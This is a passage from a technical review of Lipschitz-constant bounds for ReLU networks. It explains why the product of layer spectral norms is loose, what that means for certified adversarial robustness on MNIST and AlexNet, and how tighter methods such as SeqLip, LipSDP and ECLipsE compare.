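Between 4 and 10 layers, the product for the MNIST networks grows about 26,000-fold, or 5.4-fold per added layer, which is close to AlexNet's typical norm of 5.5. The steepest slope the search found grows only about fourfold. In the dense networks, the product grows almost 600-fold while the near-exact constant grows 2.6-fold. The extra layers thus make the networks somewhat steeper, but most of the product's growth comes from the bound getting looser.

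The last column probably overstates this for MNIST. On the ten-layer dense network, simulated annealing found a slope of 5.8 where the grid found 17.1, and it may miss more in the far larger input space of an image. If it understated the MNIST slope by the same factor of three, the ratio at ten layers would still be about 14,000.

If the MNIST inputs run from 0 to 1, a classifier would need a margin of 74 with four layers to certify an l2 radius of 0.3, a modest target for this data set. It would need 335 with five layers, about 5,200 with seven and about 1.9 million with ten. Even the four-layer network is therefore a poor candidate for this certificate, although its product is only seven times the steepest slope found.

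Replacing the spectral norms with Frobenius norms makes the bound much looser. For the dense networks, the product of Frobenius norms is 648 with four layers and 7.3 million with ten, which is 20 and 380 times the product of spectral norms.

### Comparison with measured slopes

The true Lipschitz constants of AlexNet and GoogleNet are unknown, so the looseness of their products is uncertain. Zou and colleagues looked for lower bounds on the constants by drawing a million random pairs of ImageNet images and dividing the distance between the features by the distance between the images. The largest ratio was 0.0073 for AlexNet and 0.048 for GoogleNet. The products are 340,000 and 2 × 10^14 times as large, respectively.

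These ratios are valid but weak lower limits on the Lipschitz constant, because two unrelated photographs lie far apart, and a network can be very steep over a short distance without changing its output much over a long one. Zou and colleagues therefore also calculated AlexNet's slope at each of 500 images, which is the most that the network stretches an infinitesimal change to that image. The largest slope was 1.44, about 200 times the largest ratio from random pairs, so sampling pairs alone would have badly underestimated the constant.

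The product for AlexNet's convolutions, 2,511, is about 1,700 times this slope of 1.44. Zou and colleagues think that 1.44 may be close to the true constant, since images from a single class, the tench, gave about the same range as the mixed sample. They also tested 50 images of random noise and found much smaller slopes. These tests are reasonable evidence about photographs but weaker evidence about the global constant, which covers every possible input. A search for steep points might find larger slopes at inputs that resemble neither photographs nor noise, so we can safely conclude only that the constant is at least 1.44. We don't know how much of the factor of 1,700 is looseness in the bound, but Zou and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a good deal of it is. A layer may never produce the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU and max-pooling tend to bring points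 closer together.

### Comparison with other certificates

A better test is to compare the product with other guaranteed bounds. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, introduce an algorithm that bounds every entry of a network's matrix of partial derivatives over a chosen region around an input. They compare its bounds with the product, which they call "naive", on MNIST networks with 5, 7 and 10 layers and on a ten-layer network for CIFAR-10. All constants are for the l-infinity norm.

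As the region grows, RecurJac's bound rises and then levels off at a value that holds for the whole input space. Even this global bound is orders of magnitude below the product on every network, so at a fixed margin it certifies a radius larger by the same factor.

Zhang and colleagues report certified radii for two MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. They compare RecurJac with Fast-Lip, an earlier algorithm that also bounds the slope near one image. The radii below are averages over 100 images, for perturbations that would change the prediction to the runner-up class.

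| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.042 | 0.074 |

An l-infinity radius of 0.023 allows an attacker to change every pixel by up to 5.8 grey levels at once. This is well short of the 0.3 used in the adversarial training attacks, but it covers many images other than the original. A bound 100 times as large at the same margin would shrink the radius to 0.06 grey levels, which would cover no other image. Ordinary training therefore does not rule out certification, at least for shallow networks on a simple data set, since a different proof about the same kind of network can certify changes large enough for an image file to store.

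RecurJac's better radii take more computing time, because it needs a new calculation for each image and each region size. On the ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, one calculation took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, and more accurate variants took hours. Zhang and colleagues divide the range up to the radius into 30 steps when they certify an image, which multiplies the time needed per image.

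Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, describe the global product as the only guaranteed bound besides their own that could be applied to networks as large as AlexNet. Researchers kept quoting the product for large networks partly because they long had no better alternative. Avant and Morgansen call it "very conservative" and report that their own bound, which holds only near a given input, certifies radii that are orders of magnitude larger on AlexNet and on VGG-16, a deeper classifier.

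### An uncertified image may still be safe

Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a tiny certified radius does not prove a network is vulnerable. The evidence that AlexNet has adversarial images comes entirely from the attacks.

A small certified radius can result from real adversarial images near the input as well as from a loose bound. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked small MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way. In one with two hidden layers of 100 units, distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. That is an l2 length of 1.6, close to a conventional MNIST certification target of 1.58. No valid method could certify many of this network's images at radii much larger than that, because adversarial images lie within them. Random noise would not have revealed these adversarial images, since noise with an l2 length of about 2.8 caused no errors in the same network.

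Liang and Huang prove in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* that large layer norms need not give a network a large global Lipschitz constant, and that a large global constant need not make the network steep near real images. The usual argument relies on both steps to conclude that small perturbations change the predictions of a network with large layer norms.

The first gap is between the product of the layer norms and the network's global Lipschitz constant. Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have layers with arbitrarily large norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(100x), and its output is 100 times the first unit minus 100 times the second. The two terms always cancel, so the Lipschitz constant is 0, but each weight matrix has a norm of about 141 and the product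 of the norms is 20,000.

The second failure is that the global constant can exceed the slope near the data. Liang and Huang prove that if inputs from different classes lie more than twice the attack size apart, a network can classify every input correctly under every allowed attack and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The network can be steep between the classes, where there are no data.

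Consider a classifier with one input, whose two classes sit at x = −1 and x = 1. Let the difference between its two logits be

g(x) = ReLU(1000x + 1) − ReLU(1000x − 1) − 1.

This function equals −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and rises between them in a narrow band around 0. The prediction at x = 1 stays correct for every perturbation smaller than 1. Since g is already a logit difference, its certificate needs no factor √2. Its exact Lipschitz constant is 1,000, which certifies a radius of 0.001. The product of the layer norms is 2,000, which certifies 0.0005. Almost all of the shortfall from the true radius of 1 comes from the steep band and would remain even with the exact constant.

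Both theorems show only that such networks exist, and training might never produce them. Liang and Huang therefore measured the layer norms of convolutional networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training. The norms were comparable to or larger than those of networks trained in the ordinary way. When they penalised or clipped the norms during training, accuracy on ordinary test images improved but robustness to attack fell slightly. They conclude that forcing the norms down may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness.

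The result about adversarially trained networks is the stronger of the two, because it describes the norms of networks that resist attacks well. It is consistent with the radii that Zhang and colleagues certified on MNIST, where adversarial training raised the average certified radius against the runner-up class 5.1-fold in three-layer networks and 3.5-fold in four-layer networks. If layer norms stay the same or grow under such training, as Liang and Huang found for convolutional networks, the radius certified by the product can increase only if the margins grow as well. Ranking ordinary networks by their products is therefore not a reliable way to tell which ones are harder to attack.

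The claim that small norms are ineffective has weaker support. Liang and Huang cite a published CIFAR-10 network with orthogonal convolutions, each of which has an l2 norm of at most 1. When they attacked it with AutoAttack at an l-infinity size of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. But an l-infinity change of that size can be about twelve times as long in l2 as the usual certification radius of 36/255. The network is designed to limit sensitivity in l2, so the test mostly measures its behaviour far outside the range that a certificate from its norms would cover. Their own experiments penalise norms only mildly, so they also provide little evidence about certification. A penalty that halves every norm in AlexNet would divide the product by 256, but at an unchanged margin of 10 the certified radius would still be only 0.0023, a little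 over half a grey level in one pixel value.

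## Why does the product exceed the true constant?

The product bound multiplies the layers' largest stretches, as if every layer stretched the same perturbation by its maximum. In a network, the earlier layers determine the direction of the perturbation that reaches each layer, and ReLU removes part of it. The layers therefore seldom all stretch a perturbation by their maximum, and the shortfalls compound from layer to layer.

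### When the product is exact

Near almost every input x, a small enough change to x switches no ReLU unit on or off, so the network acts as a linear map there. The matrix of this map is the Jacobian,

J(x) = W_K · D_{K−1}(x) · W_{K−1} · … · D_1(x) · W_1.

Here D_k(x) is the diagonal matrix of ReLU gates for hidden layer k, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the entries are slopes between 0 and 1. Scaman and Virmaux start from the fact that the global Lipschitz constant L equals the largest spectral norm of J(x) over all inputs. A straight line between two inputs passes through regions where the network is linear, and within each region the output moves by at most ‖J(x)‖ times the distance covered.

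Each weight matrix W_k has a unit input direction v_k that it stretches most. It turns v_k into ‖W_k‖ · u_k, where u_k is another unit vector. (These are the matrix's top singular vectors.) For a perturbation to grow by the full product, it has to start along v_1, which W_1 turns into ‖W_1‖ · u_1. The gates then keep some entries of u_1 and set the others to zero. W_2 applies its full stretch only if the remaining vector still has length 1 and points along v_2, and the same holds at every later layer. The product is therefore exact only if some input x satisfies

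D_k(x) · u_k = ± v_{k+1}

at every hidden layer k. If several directions tie for the largest stretch, any of them will do.

This condition is demanding because gates can change a vector only by setting entries to zero. If D_k(x) · u_k has length 1, the gates have removed no non-zero entry of u_k, so every unit at which u_k is non-zero must be active, and u_k must already equal v_{k+1} up to sign. The top singular vectors of a dense layer usually have no zero entries, so in a typical dense network the product can be exact only if a single input activates every hidden unit.

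The error comes from combining layers. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* that the bound is exact for a typical layer with a square weight matrix followed by an activation function. For ReLU, this is because some input activates all the units, and near that input the layer can stretch a small change by the full ‖W‖. When another weight matrix follows the activation function, the bound can be arbitrarily loose.

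Two effects contribute to the gap between the product and the true constant L. Let G be the largest spectral norm the Jacobian formula can give when each gate can be set to 0 or 1 independently. Then L ≤ G ≤ product. The product can exceed G because the direction in which one layer's output is stretched most may not line up with the direction the next layer stretches most. G can exceed L because some combinations of gates are not produced by any input.

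### Misaligned layers

A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output can show the effect of misalignment alone. Let the first weight matrix be diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and let the output weights be (1, 3). The norms are 3 and √10, so their product is 9.49. With both gates open, the Jacobian is (1 · 3, 3 · 1) = (3, 3), which has length 4.24. With only one gate open, its length is 3. The true constant is therefore 4.24, less than half the product.

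The first layer stretches the first coordinate most, but the output depends mainly on the second. Every combination of gates occurs for some input, so L = G, and the product exceeds the true constant only because the layers are misaligned. The gap would be the same without the ReLUs, because the product of the two matrices' norms already exceeds the norm of their product by the same factor.

Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much misalignment typically costs when the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers are unrelated. Suppose that each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others. Passing from layer k to layer k + 1 then multiplies the perturbation by ‖W_k‖ and ‖W_{k+1}‖, as in the product, but also by the overlap between the gated vector D_k · u_k and v_{k+1}. With u_i and v_i for the entries of u_k and v_{k+1}, this overlap is the absolute value of

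sum over units i of (gate i) · u_i · v_i.

They calculate the largest overlap that any setting of the gates can achieve.

1. The best gates keep all the positive terms u_i · v_i and delete the negative ones, or the reverse. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) have an overlap of 0 with all gates open, but 0.5 if only the first two are open.
2. A random unit vector of length-n can be generated by drawing n independent values from a standard normal distribution and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector, which is close to √n. For two such vectors, the sum of the positive terms is then close to the average positive part of U · V, where U and V are independent standard normal values.
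3. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the average of |U · V| is 2/π. By symmetry, the positive part accounts for half of it, which is 1/π, or about 0.318.

Each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π, even with the best possible gates. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the product would be too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. The ReLU gates help the signal pass through in this setting, because with every gate open, positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the overlap has a typical size of 1/√n, or about 0.03 at a width of 1,000.

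The factor 1/π rests on several assumptions. The layers must be wide, the top singular vectors must be independent and uniformly random, and the other singular values must be negligible. Scaman and Virmaux also prove a version that allows for the second-largest singular value. Let r be its ratio to the largest, taken here to be the same in every layer, and let a be the best overlap. Each activation layer then multiplies the bound by at most

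√((1 − 2r) · a² + 2r + r²).

With a = 1/π, the guaranteed improvement shrinks quickly as r grows:

| Ratio r | Factor per activation layer | Reduction of the product over five linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 97-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.346 | 70-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.540 | 12-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.855 | 1.9-fold |

Above a ratio of about 0.41, the formula guarantees no improvement. The product may still be loose there, but the overlap of the top singular vectors no longer proves it, because a perturbation can pass through the other directions. The small example shows a milder form of this effect. The overlap of 0.316 between its top directions would alone give a slope of 3, but the first layer's weaker direction raises the constant to 4.24.

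Scaman and Virmaux checked the estimate on artificial networks with 100 units per layer, random singular vectors and a chosen ratio r. When r was small, the bound from their refined algorithm fell with depth at the rate expected from the factor 1/π. The factor can be smaller than this, although they describe this setting as the best improvement one can hope for. If u_k and v_{k+1} are non-zero at different units, the factor is 0 whatever the gates.

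Trained layers are not independent, as Luo and colleagues point out, and training can create the alignment that would make the product exact. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018) proves this for networks without activation functions. Gradient descent changes neighbouring layers in a coordinated way, so the difference between W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ stays bounded throughout training. If the weights keep growing, this difference becomes negligible relative to the matrices, and u_k turns towards v_{k+1}. The largest singular value of each matrix also comes to dominate the others. The ratio of the product of the norms to the true constant then approaches 1.

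ReLU networks do not appear to follow this pattern closely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the overlap between neighbouring layers' singular vectors in larger networks, including a transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network). The layers are not aligned when training starts. Shortly afterwards, the top singular vectors align slightly, and this alignment then becomes more diffuse. The pattern is clearer between the transformer's query and key matrices, which have no activation function between them.

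These measurements make it unlikely that the product is close to exact in such networks, but they do not confirm the factor 1/π. They give the overlap between singular vectors before any gates are chosen, and an overlap near zero can become much larger once the gates remove the conflicting terms.

### Gates that cannot be open together

The product can also be loose when neighbouring layers are perfectly aligned. Any number x can be written as

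x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

because one of the two terms is always zero. As a network, this formula has two hidden units with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). Each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product is 2, although the network leaves its input unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Here u_1 and v_2 are aligned because they are the same vector, (1, −1)/√2. The bound would be exact if both gates could be open at once, but a positive x opens only the first and a negative x opens only the second. The slope of each block is therefore half of what its weights allow.

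A stack of K of these blocks still leaves x unchanged, so its true constant is 1, but the product is 2^K, which is 1,024 for ten blocks and about a million for twenty. Merging the output weights of each block with the input weights of the next does not reduce the product. Each of the K − 1 merged matrices has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and norm 2, and the first and last layers each have norm √2, so the product is still 2^K.

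No method that looks only at the weights can improve on this bound. To see why, keep all the weights and add a bias of 1 to every hidden unit. A block now computes

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1).

For x between −1 and 1, both units are active and the block outputs 2x. The next block also doubles its input if that input is between −1 and 1. In a stack of ten blocks, every unit is active when x is between −1/512 and 1/512, so the network has a slope of 1,024 there. With K blocks, the Lipschitz constant of the biased network is exactly 2^K.

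The networks with and without biases have identical weights, so a method that ignores biases must return the same number for both. That number must be at least 2^K to be a valid bound for the biased network, which makes it at least 2^K times too large for the unbiased one, however much computation the method uses.

The argument extends to every dense ReLU network. Large enough positive or negative biases, set layer by layer, can produce any combination of gates at the input x = 0, so for some choice of biases the true constant equals G, the largest slope with free gates. G is therefore the smallest valid bound that a method can derive from the weights alone. A better calculation from the weights can in principle remove the contribution of misalignment, but removing the gap between G and L requires the biases too. In a convolutional network, all units of a channel share one bias, so fewer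 combinations are possible and a weights-only method could sometimes give a valid bound below G.

Kuang and colleagues make the same point with a single hidden layer of d units. Every input weight is 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product is d. If all biases are equal and d is even, the units cancel in pairs and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only half the units are active for x between −1 and 1. These units all have the same output sign, so the slope there has size d/2. With 100 units, changing only the biases raises the true constant from 0 to 50, while the product stays at 100.

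Networks that use sine instead of ReLU can show an even wider range. A sum of 2d copies of sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 2d, which equals its product bound. Shifting every other copy by π makes the terms cancel, so the constant drops to 0.

For ReLU networks, setting all biases to zero gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that a given set of weights allows. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to extend results from networks without biases to networks with them. Far enough from the origin, the weighted inputs are so much larger than the biases that the network behaves as if it had none. Any slope of the unbiased network therefore also appears in the biased one. For fixed weights, the true constant of a dense ReLU network lies between its value without biases and G. In the stack of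 identity blocks, these bounds are 1 and 2^K.

### Dead units

A dead unit is one whose gate never opens, so its weights have no effect on the output although their norms still enter the product. Kuang and colleagues give a network with one unit in each of two layers:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is 0 for every input. The true constant is therefore 0, but the product is 1,000 · 1,000, or one million. G is also one million, because suitable biases would allow both units to be active together. Showing that the second unit is never active requires information about the range of y, and computing such ranges exactly is intractable for large networks.

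A unit can also be inactive on all the training images without being dead. Kuang and colleagues consider a unit ReLU(1000h) whose input h is negative on the whole training set but positive on unfamiliar data. The unit has no effect near the training images, but its slope of 1,000 counts towards the true global constant and so does not make the product bound loose.

### Rescaled weights

Networks with different weights can compute the same function but have different products. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λh) = λ · ReLU(h), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. The true constant and the margins stay the same, but the norms of the two weight matrices, and therefore their product, can change.

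In the earlier example with first-layer weights 3 and 1 and output weights (1, 3), setting λ = 100 for the first unit changes the first-layer weights to 300 and 1 and the output weights to (0.01, 3). The product rises from 9.49 to 900. Setting λ = 1/3 instead changes the first-layer weights to 1 and 1 and the output weights to (3, 3), and the product falls to 1 · √18 = 4.24, which equals the true constant. All the misalignment in the original network therefore came from how the weights were distributed between its layers.

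Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product, but rescaling cannot always bring the product down to the true constant. It never helps with the identity blocks, because the rescaled product is still a valid bound computed from weights alone and so cannot fall below 2^K. Rescaling a whole layer evenly leaves the product unchanged, because the next layer's norm changes by the inverse factor.

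Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of uneven scaling on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to at least 97% test accuracy. They searched for the scale of each hidden unit that made the product smallest, which lowered it from 26.78 to 21.94, a factor of 1.22. A bound that takes more computation gave 17.88 on the same network, so the original product was at least 1.5 times the true constant, and uneven scaling explains part of the excess. They tested only one shallow network, so the result does not show how much uneven scaling contributes in deeper ones.

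Networks without activation functions show the underlying problem in its simplest form. Suppose that a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, so its true constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that the product of the norms is also 1 only if every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. For the last matrix W_K, the argument is short. The earlier matrices together must equal its inverse, so

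product ≥ ‖W_K‖ · ‖W_K⁻¹‖ = condition number of W_K.

If W_K stretches one direction ten times as much as another, the earlier layers have to compensate, and the product is at least 10. The usual training loss does not directly penalize this, because it depends only on the function that the layers compute together. Since different weights can compute the same function, a training method can also lower the product without changing the function, as Kuang and colleagues do.

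### Random networks

The examples so far use weights chosen to make the bound loose. Random weights show whether it is also loose in a typical network before training. In a network of ten square layers at the standard ReLU initialisation, each layer has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the product bound is about 33,000.

This initialisation is meant to keep signals at a constant size. On average, the matrix doubles the squared length of a vector and ReLU then halves it. A typical vector therefore keeps its length through the layer, while the bound allows for growth by a factor of 2.83. A factor of 2 comes from direction, because the matrix stretches a typical vector by only √2, half its maximum. The remaining factor of √2 comes from the gates, which close for about half of the units.

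Dirksen and colleagues prove that this behaviour persists through many layers. Suppose a network has L hidden layers and its width is at least a constant times L² · ln(eL). For a fixed input and a small perturbation in a fixed direction, the perturbation's length after any number of hidden layers is very likely to be between 1/2 and e (about 2.72) times its initial length. The growth does not accumulate because each layer's weights are drawn independently of the direction that reaches it. The gates do depend on the weights, which complicates the proof, but Dirksen and colleagues show that, at a fixed input, the gates can be replaced by independent coin tosses without changing the distribution of the result.

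A Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input and the worst direction, so a result about a fixed input and direction is not enough to determine it. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) settled how the constant grows with the number of inputs, d, for random networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The constant is of order √d under their initialisation, which uses smaller weights than usual in the first layer and larger ones in the last. Under the standard initialisation, it does not grow with d.

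For deeper networks, their lower bound was still of order √d, but their upper bound on the average Lipschitz constant contained the factor 2.83^L. This left open whether the constant of random networks grows exponentially with depth or whether the upper bound, like the product, overestimates it.

Dirksen and colleagues closed most of this gap. They prove that, for sufficiently wide networks without biases, the l2 constant is of order √(d · ln(eL)), with upper and lower bounds that match up to a fixed factor. The network is therefore steeper at its worst input than at a typical one by a factor of only about √ln(eL). The table compares how depth affects the product and the true constant.

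| Hidden layers | Factor from square layers in the product | Factor √ln(eL) in the true constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 11,600 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^44 | 2.4 |

A network with ten hidden layers has nine square matrices between its first and last layers, so the entry is 11,600 and not 33,000. Both columns leave out factors that do not depend on depth. In wide networks, the first and last layers make the bound looser still. With Geuchen and colleagues' initialisation, the last layer alone has a norm of about √N. However, perturbations of the input reach that layer only through a d-dimensional subspace, and the projection of a random row of weights onto such a subspace has a length of only about √d.

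The usual random biases do not restore the exponential growth. Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √d · (√L + √ln N) for biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution. The identity blocks reach 2^K because their biases keep every unit active at one input, and random biases are very unlikely to do anything similar in a wide random network.

The matching bounds in the theorem about the worst input require a width of at least a constant times d · L⁶ · ln(eL). If this constant were 1, a network with d = 784 inputs and L = 10 hidden layers would need about 2.6 billion units per layer. The result for a fixed input is closer to practice because, with a constant of 1, it would require only 330 units per layer at the same depth. For networks of ordinary size, the theory therefore shows that typical slopes stay moderate, but it doesn't prove this for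 the steepest slope.

*On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) proves a related bound that covers every direction at given inputs. For random ReLU networks that apply the same weight matrix at each of L steps, the product of the gated matrices has a spectral norm of at most order L³. For 100 steps, L³ is a million, while the product of the separate norms, at 2.83 per step, is about 10^45. The growth at the given inputs is polynomial even though the reused matrix stretches the same direction most at every step, which might seem to favour alignment.

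### How the losses add up after training

Training changes the weights, so neither the factor π for random singular vectors nor the factor 2.83 for random layers has to apply to a trained network. The two-input dense networks from Scaman and Virmaux, with their near-exact constants, allow a direct check. Dividing the total looseness evenly among the activation layers gives:

| Linear layers | Activation layers | Total looseness | Looseness per activation layer |
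|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 45 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,100 | 2.2 |

Each activation layer loosens the bound by a factor of about 2, less than in either random model. These factors multiply across layers and account for the whole excess without any unusual layer. This explains why the certificate can be useless even when every layer has a moderate norm.

Misalignment between neighbouring layers accounts for only part of this loss. The refined algorithm from Scaman and Virmaux, which treats one pair of layers at a time, lowers the ten-layer bound by a factor of 7.8 but leaves it about 144 times too large. The rest must come from misalignment that appears only across longer chains of layers and from gates that no single input can open at the same time, and the published figures do not separate the two.

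## How much does a tighter global bound recover?

Tighter global bounds are smaller than the product bound by a factor of 1.5 on a small MNIST network and by factors of about 5 to 30 on some deeper ones. Each uses some information about how the layers act together, which the product discards. They are still upper bounds, because there is almost certainly no way to compute the exact constant quickly for every network.

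### Why exact computation is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of n ReLU units, and an output that adds up the units. The network's gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units. The n weight vectors are linearly independent, so every combination of active and inactive units occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the weight vectors.

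Finding the best gate values means maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube with one dimension per gate, which is NP-hard. The maximum always lies at a corner, where each gate is 0 or 1, but with 100 units there are about 10^30 corners, too many to check. A fast algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant of every two-layer ReLU network would also solve this maximisation problem quickly.

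NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out exact answers for small networks or good upper bounds for large ones. For example, a grid search is still efficient for networks with at most about five inputs.

### Searching over pairs of layers

SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, looks for the worst gates in one activation layer at a time. It factorises each weight matrix as W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, where Σ_k contains the singular values, and shares these between the two neighbouring activation layers by taking square roots. For an activation layer between two inner matrices, it computes

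max over gates D of ‖ Σ_{k+1}^{1/2} · V_{k+1}ᵀ · D · U_k · Σ_k^{1/2} ‖

and then multiplies the results for all activation layers. The first and last matrices have only one neighbouring activation layer, so they contribute their singular values in full.

SeqLip keeps the alignment between neighbouring layers. With a single hidden layer, it equals G, the largest slope when every gate is free. In the earlier example with first-layer weights 3 and 1 and output weights (1, 3), it lowers the bound from 9.49 to the true constant of 4.24. It does not account for misalignment that appears only across three or more matrices.

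The maximum still runs over every combination of gates in a layer. Scaman and Virmaux try all combinations for layers of up to 20 units. For larger layers, they search by gradient ascent and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. On convolutional networks for MNIST, this gives:

| Layers | Product | SeqLip (approximate) | Reduction | Margin needed for l2 radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
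| 4 | 174 | 86 | 2.0-fold | 36 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 2.4-fold | 142 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 3.3-fold | 1,540 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 5.4-fold | 348,000 |

The last column again assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. The reduction grows with depth, but much more slowly than the product.

For AlexNet, SeqLip lowers the value from 3.62 × 10^7 to 5.45 × 10^6. At a margin of 10, this increases the radius from 2.0 × 10^-7 to 1.3 × 10^-6, which is still too small to be useful.

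The values for MNIST and AlexNet are not strictly certificates, because a gradient search may miss the worst gates and give a result too small to be an upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux found errors of at most 1% wherever they could check against the exact maximum. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) still leaves SeqLip out of its comparison of bounds because it does not give a true upper bound.

### Using the slope limits of every unit at once

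LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and four co-authors introduced in 2019, treats all layers together and avoids the search over gates. It uses a property of ReLU that the product ignores. If a unit's input changes by v, its output changes by some amount z between 0 and v, so the two never move in opposite directions. The product relies only on |z| ≤ |v|, which would also hold for an activation function that reversed the change. One quadratic inequality expresses the stronger property:

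z · (v − z) ≥ 0.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, illustrate the difference with a network that subtracts one unit from another. Take ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), whose product bound is √10 · √2 = 4.47. Let x change by 1, and let the outputs of the two units change by z₁ and z₂. The slope limits are z₁(3 − z₁) ≥ 0 and z₂(1 − z₂) ≥ 0. Expanding the brackets confirms that

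9 − (z₁ − z₂)² = 2 · z₁(3 − z₁) + 6 · z₂(1 − z₂) + (z₁ + z₂ − 3)² + 4z₂².

No term on the right is ever negative, so the network's output changes by at most √9 = 3. The same argument works for a change in x of any size, so 3 is a valid Lipschitz bound. The true constant is 2, because both units are active for positive x and inactive for negative x. No method that uses only the weights can improve on 3, since a suitable bias would make the first unit active where the second is not.

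The factors 2 and 6 in front of the slope limits are called multipliers. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest bound is a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Here, that condition ensures that the terms left over after the slope limits are never negative. For a deep network, one large matrix covers the changes in all layers, so the method can account for misalignment across many of them.

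All of the improvement comes from treating the layers jointly. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) shows that if the programme is split into an independent problem for each layer, the solutions are the squared spectral norms. The square root of their product is the layer-wise product bound.

LipSDP has two valid variants. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, so it is faster but less accurate. In the example with first-layer weights 3 and 1 and output weights (1, 3), LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 6.44, while LipSDP-Neuron gives the true constant, 4.24.

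Another variant, LipSDP-Network, adds multipliers for pairs of units, filling the whole multiplier matrix instead of only its diagonal. Patricia Pauli and co-authors published a counterexample in 2021 in which it returns a number below the true constant, so its bounds are not certificates. The added terms rely on the false assumption that the difference between two units obeys the same slope limits as a single unit. If the inputs of an active and an inactive unit both rise by 1, the difference between their inputs does not change, but the difference between their outputs changes by 1.

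The computation LipSDP needs grows quickly with network size. Xu and Sivaranjani give its computational complexity as order n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m units, so doubling either the width or the depth multiplies it by 16. On a laptop, LipSDP-Neuron took 13 minutes for a network with 20 layers of 100 units and did not finish within 15 minutes for one with 30 layers of 80 units.

### Solving the programme layer by layer

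Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most of the large matrix in LipSDP is zero. Xu and Sivaranjani use this structure to replace the condition on the large matrix with an equivalent sequence of conditions on small ones, each the size of a single layer. Let Λ_k be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer k. Starting from the identity matrix M_0, their method, ECLipsE, computes

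M_k = Λ_k − ¼ · Λ_k · W_k · M_{k−1}⁻¹ · W_kᵀ · Λ_k

for each hidden layer in turn. With K weight matrices, the bound on the network is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K · M_{K−1}⁻¹ · W_Kᵀ.

Kuang and colleagues interpret the matrices M_k as new ways of measuring length. After each layer, M_k weights some directions of a change more than others, with the weights chosen so that the measured length never grows from one layer to the next. The intermediate measures cancel, so the final output can be compared directly with the input, whereas the product bound multiplies the norms of all the layers.

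ECLipsE sets the multipliers one layer at a time, accounting for only the next weight matrix among the later layers. It can therefore miss the best overall combination, but in practice this loosens the bound very little. ECLipsE-Fast uses a single multiplier per layer, given by a formula, so it solves no semidefinite programmes. The computation required is of order n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

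Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. They scaled each layer to a spectral norm between 0.4 and 1.8. For networks with 80 units per layer, the table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound, with the computing time in brackets.

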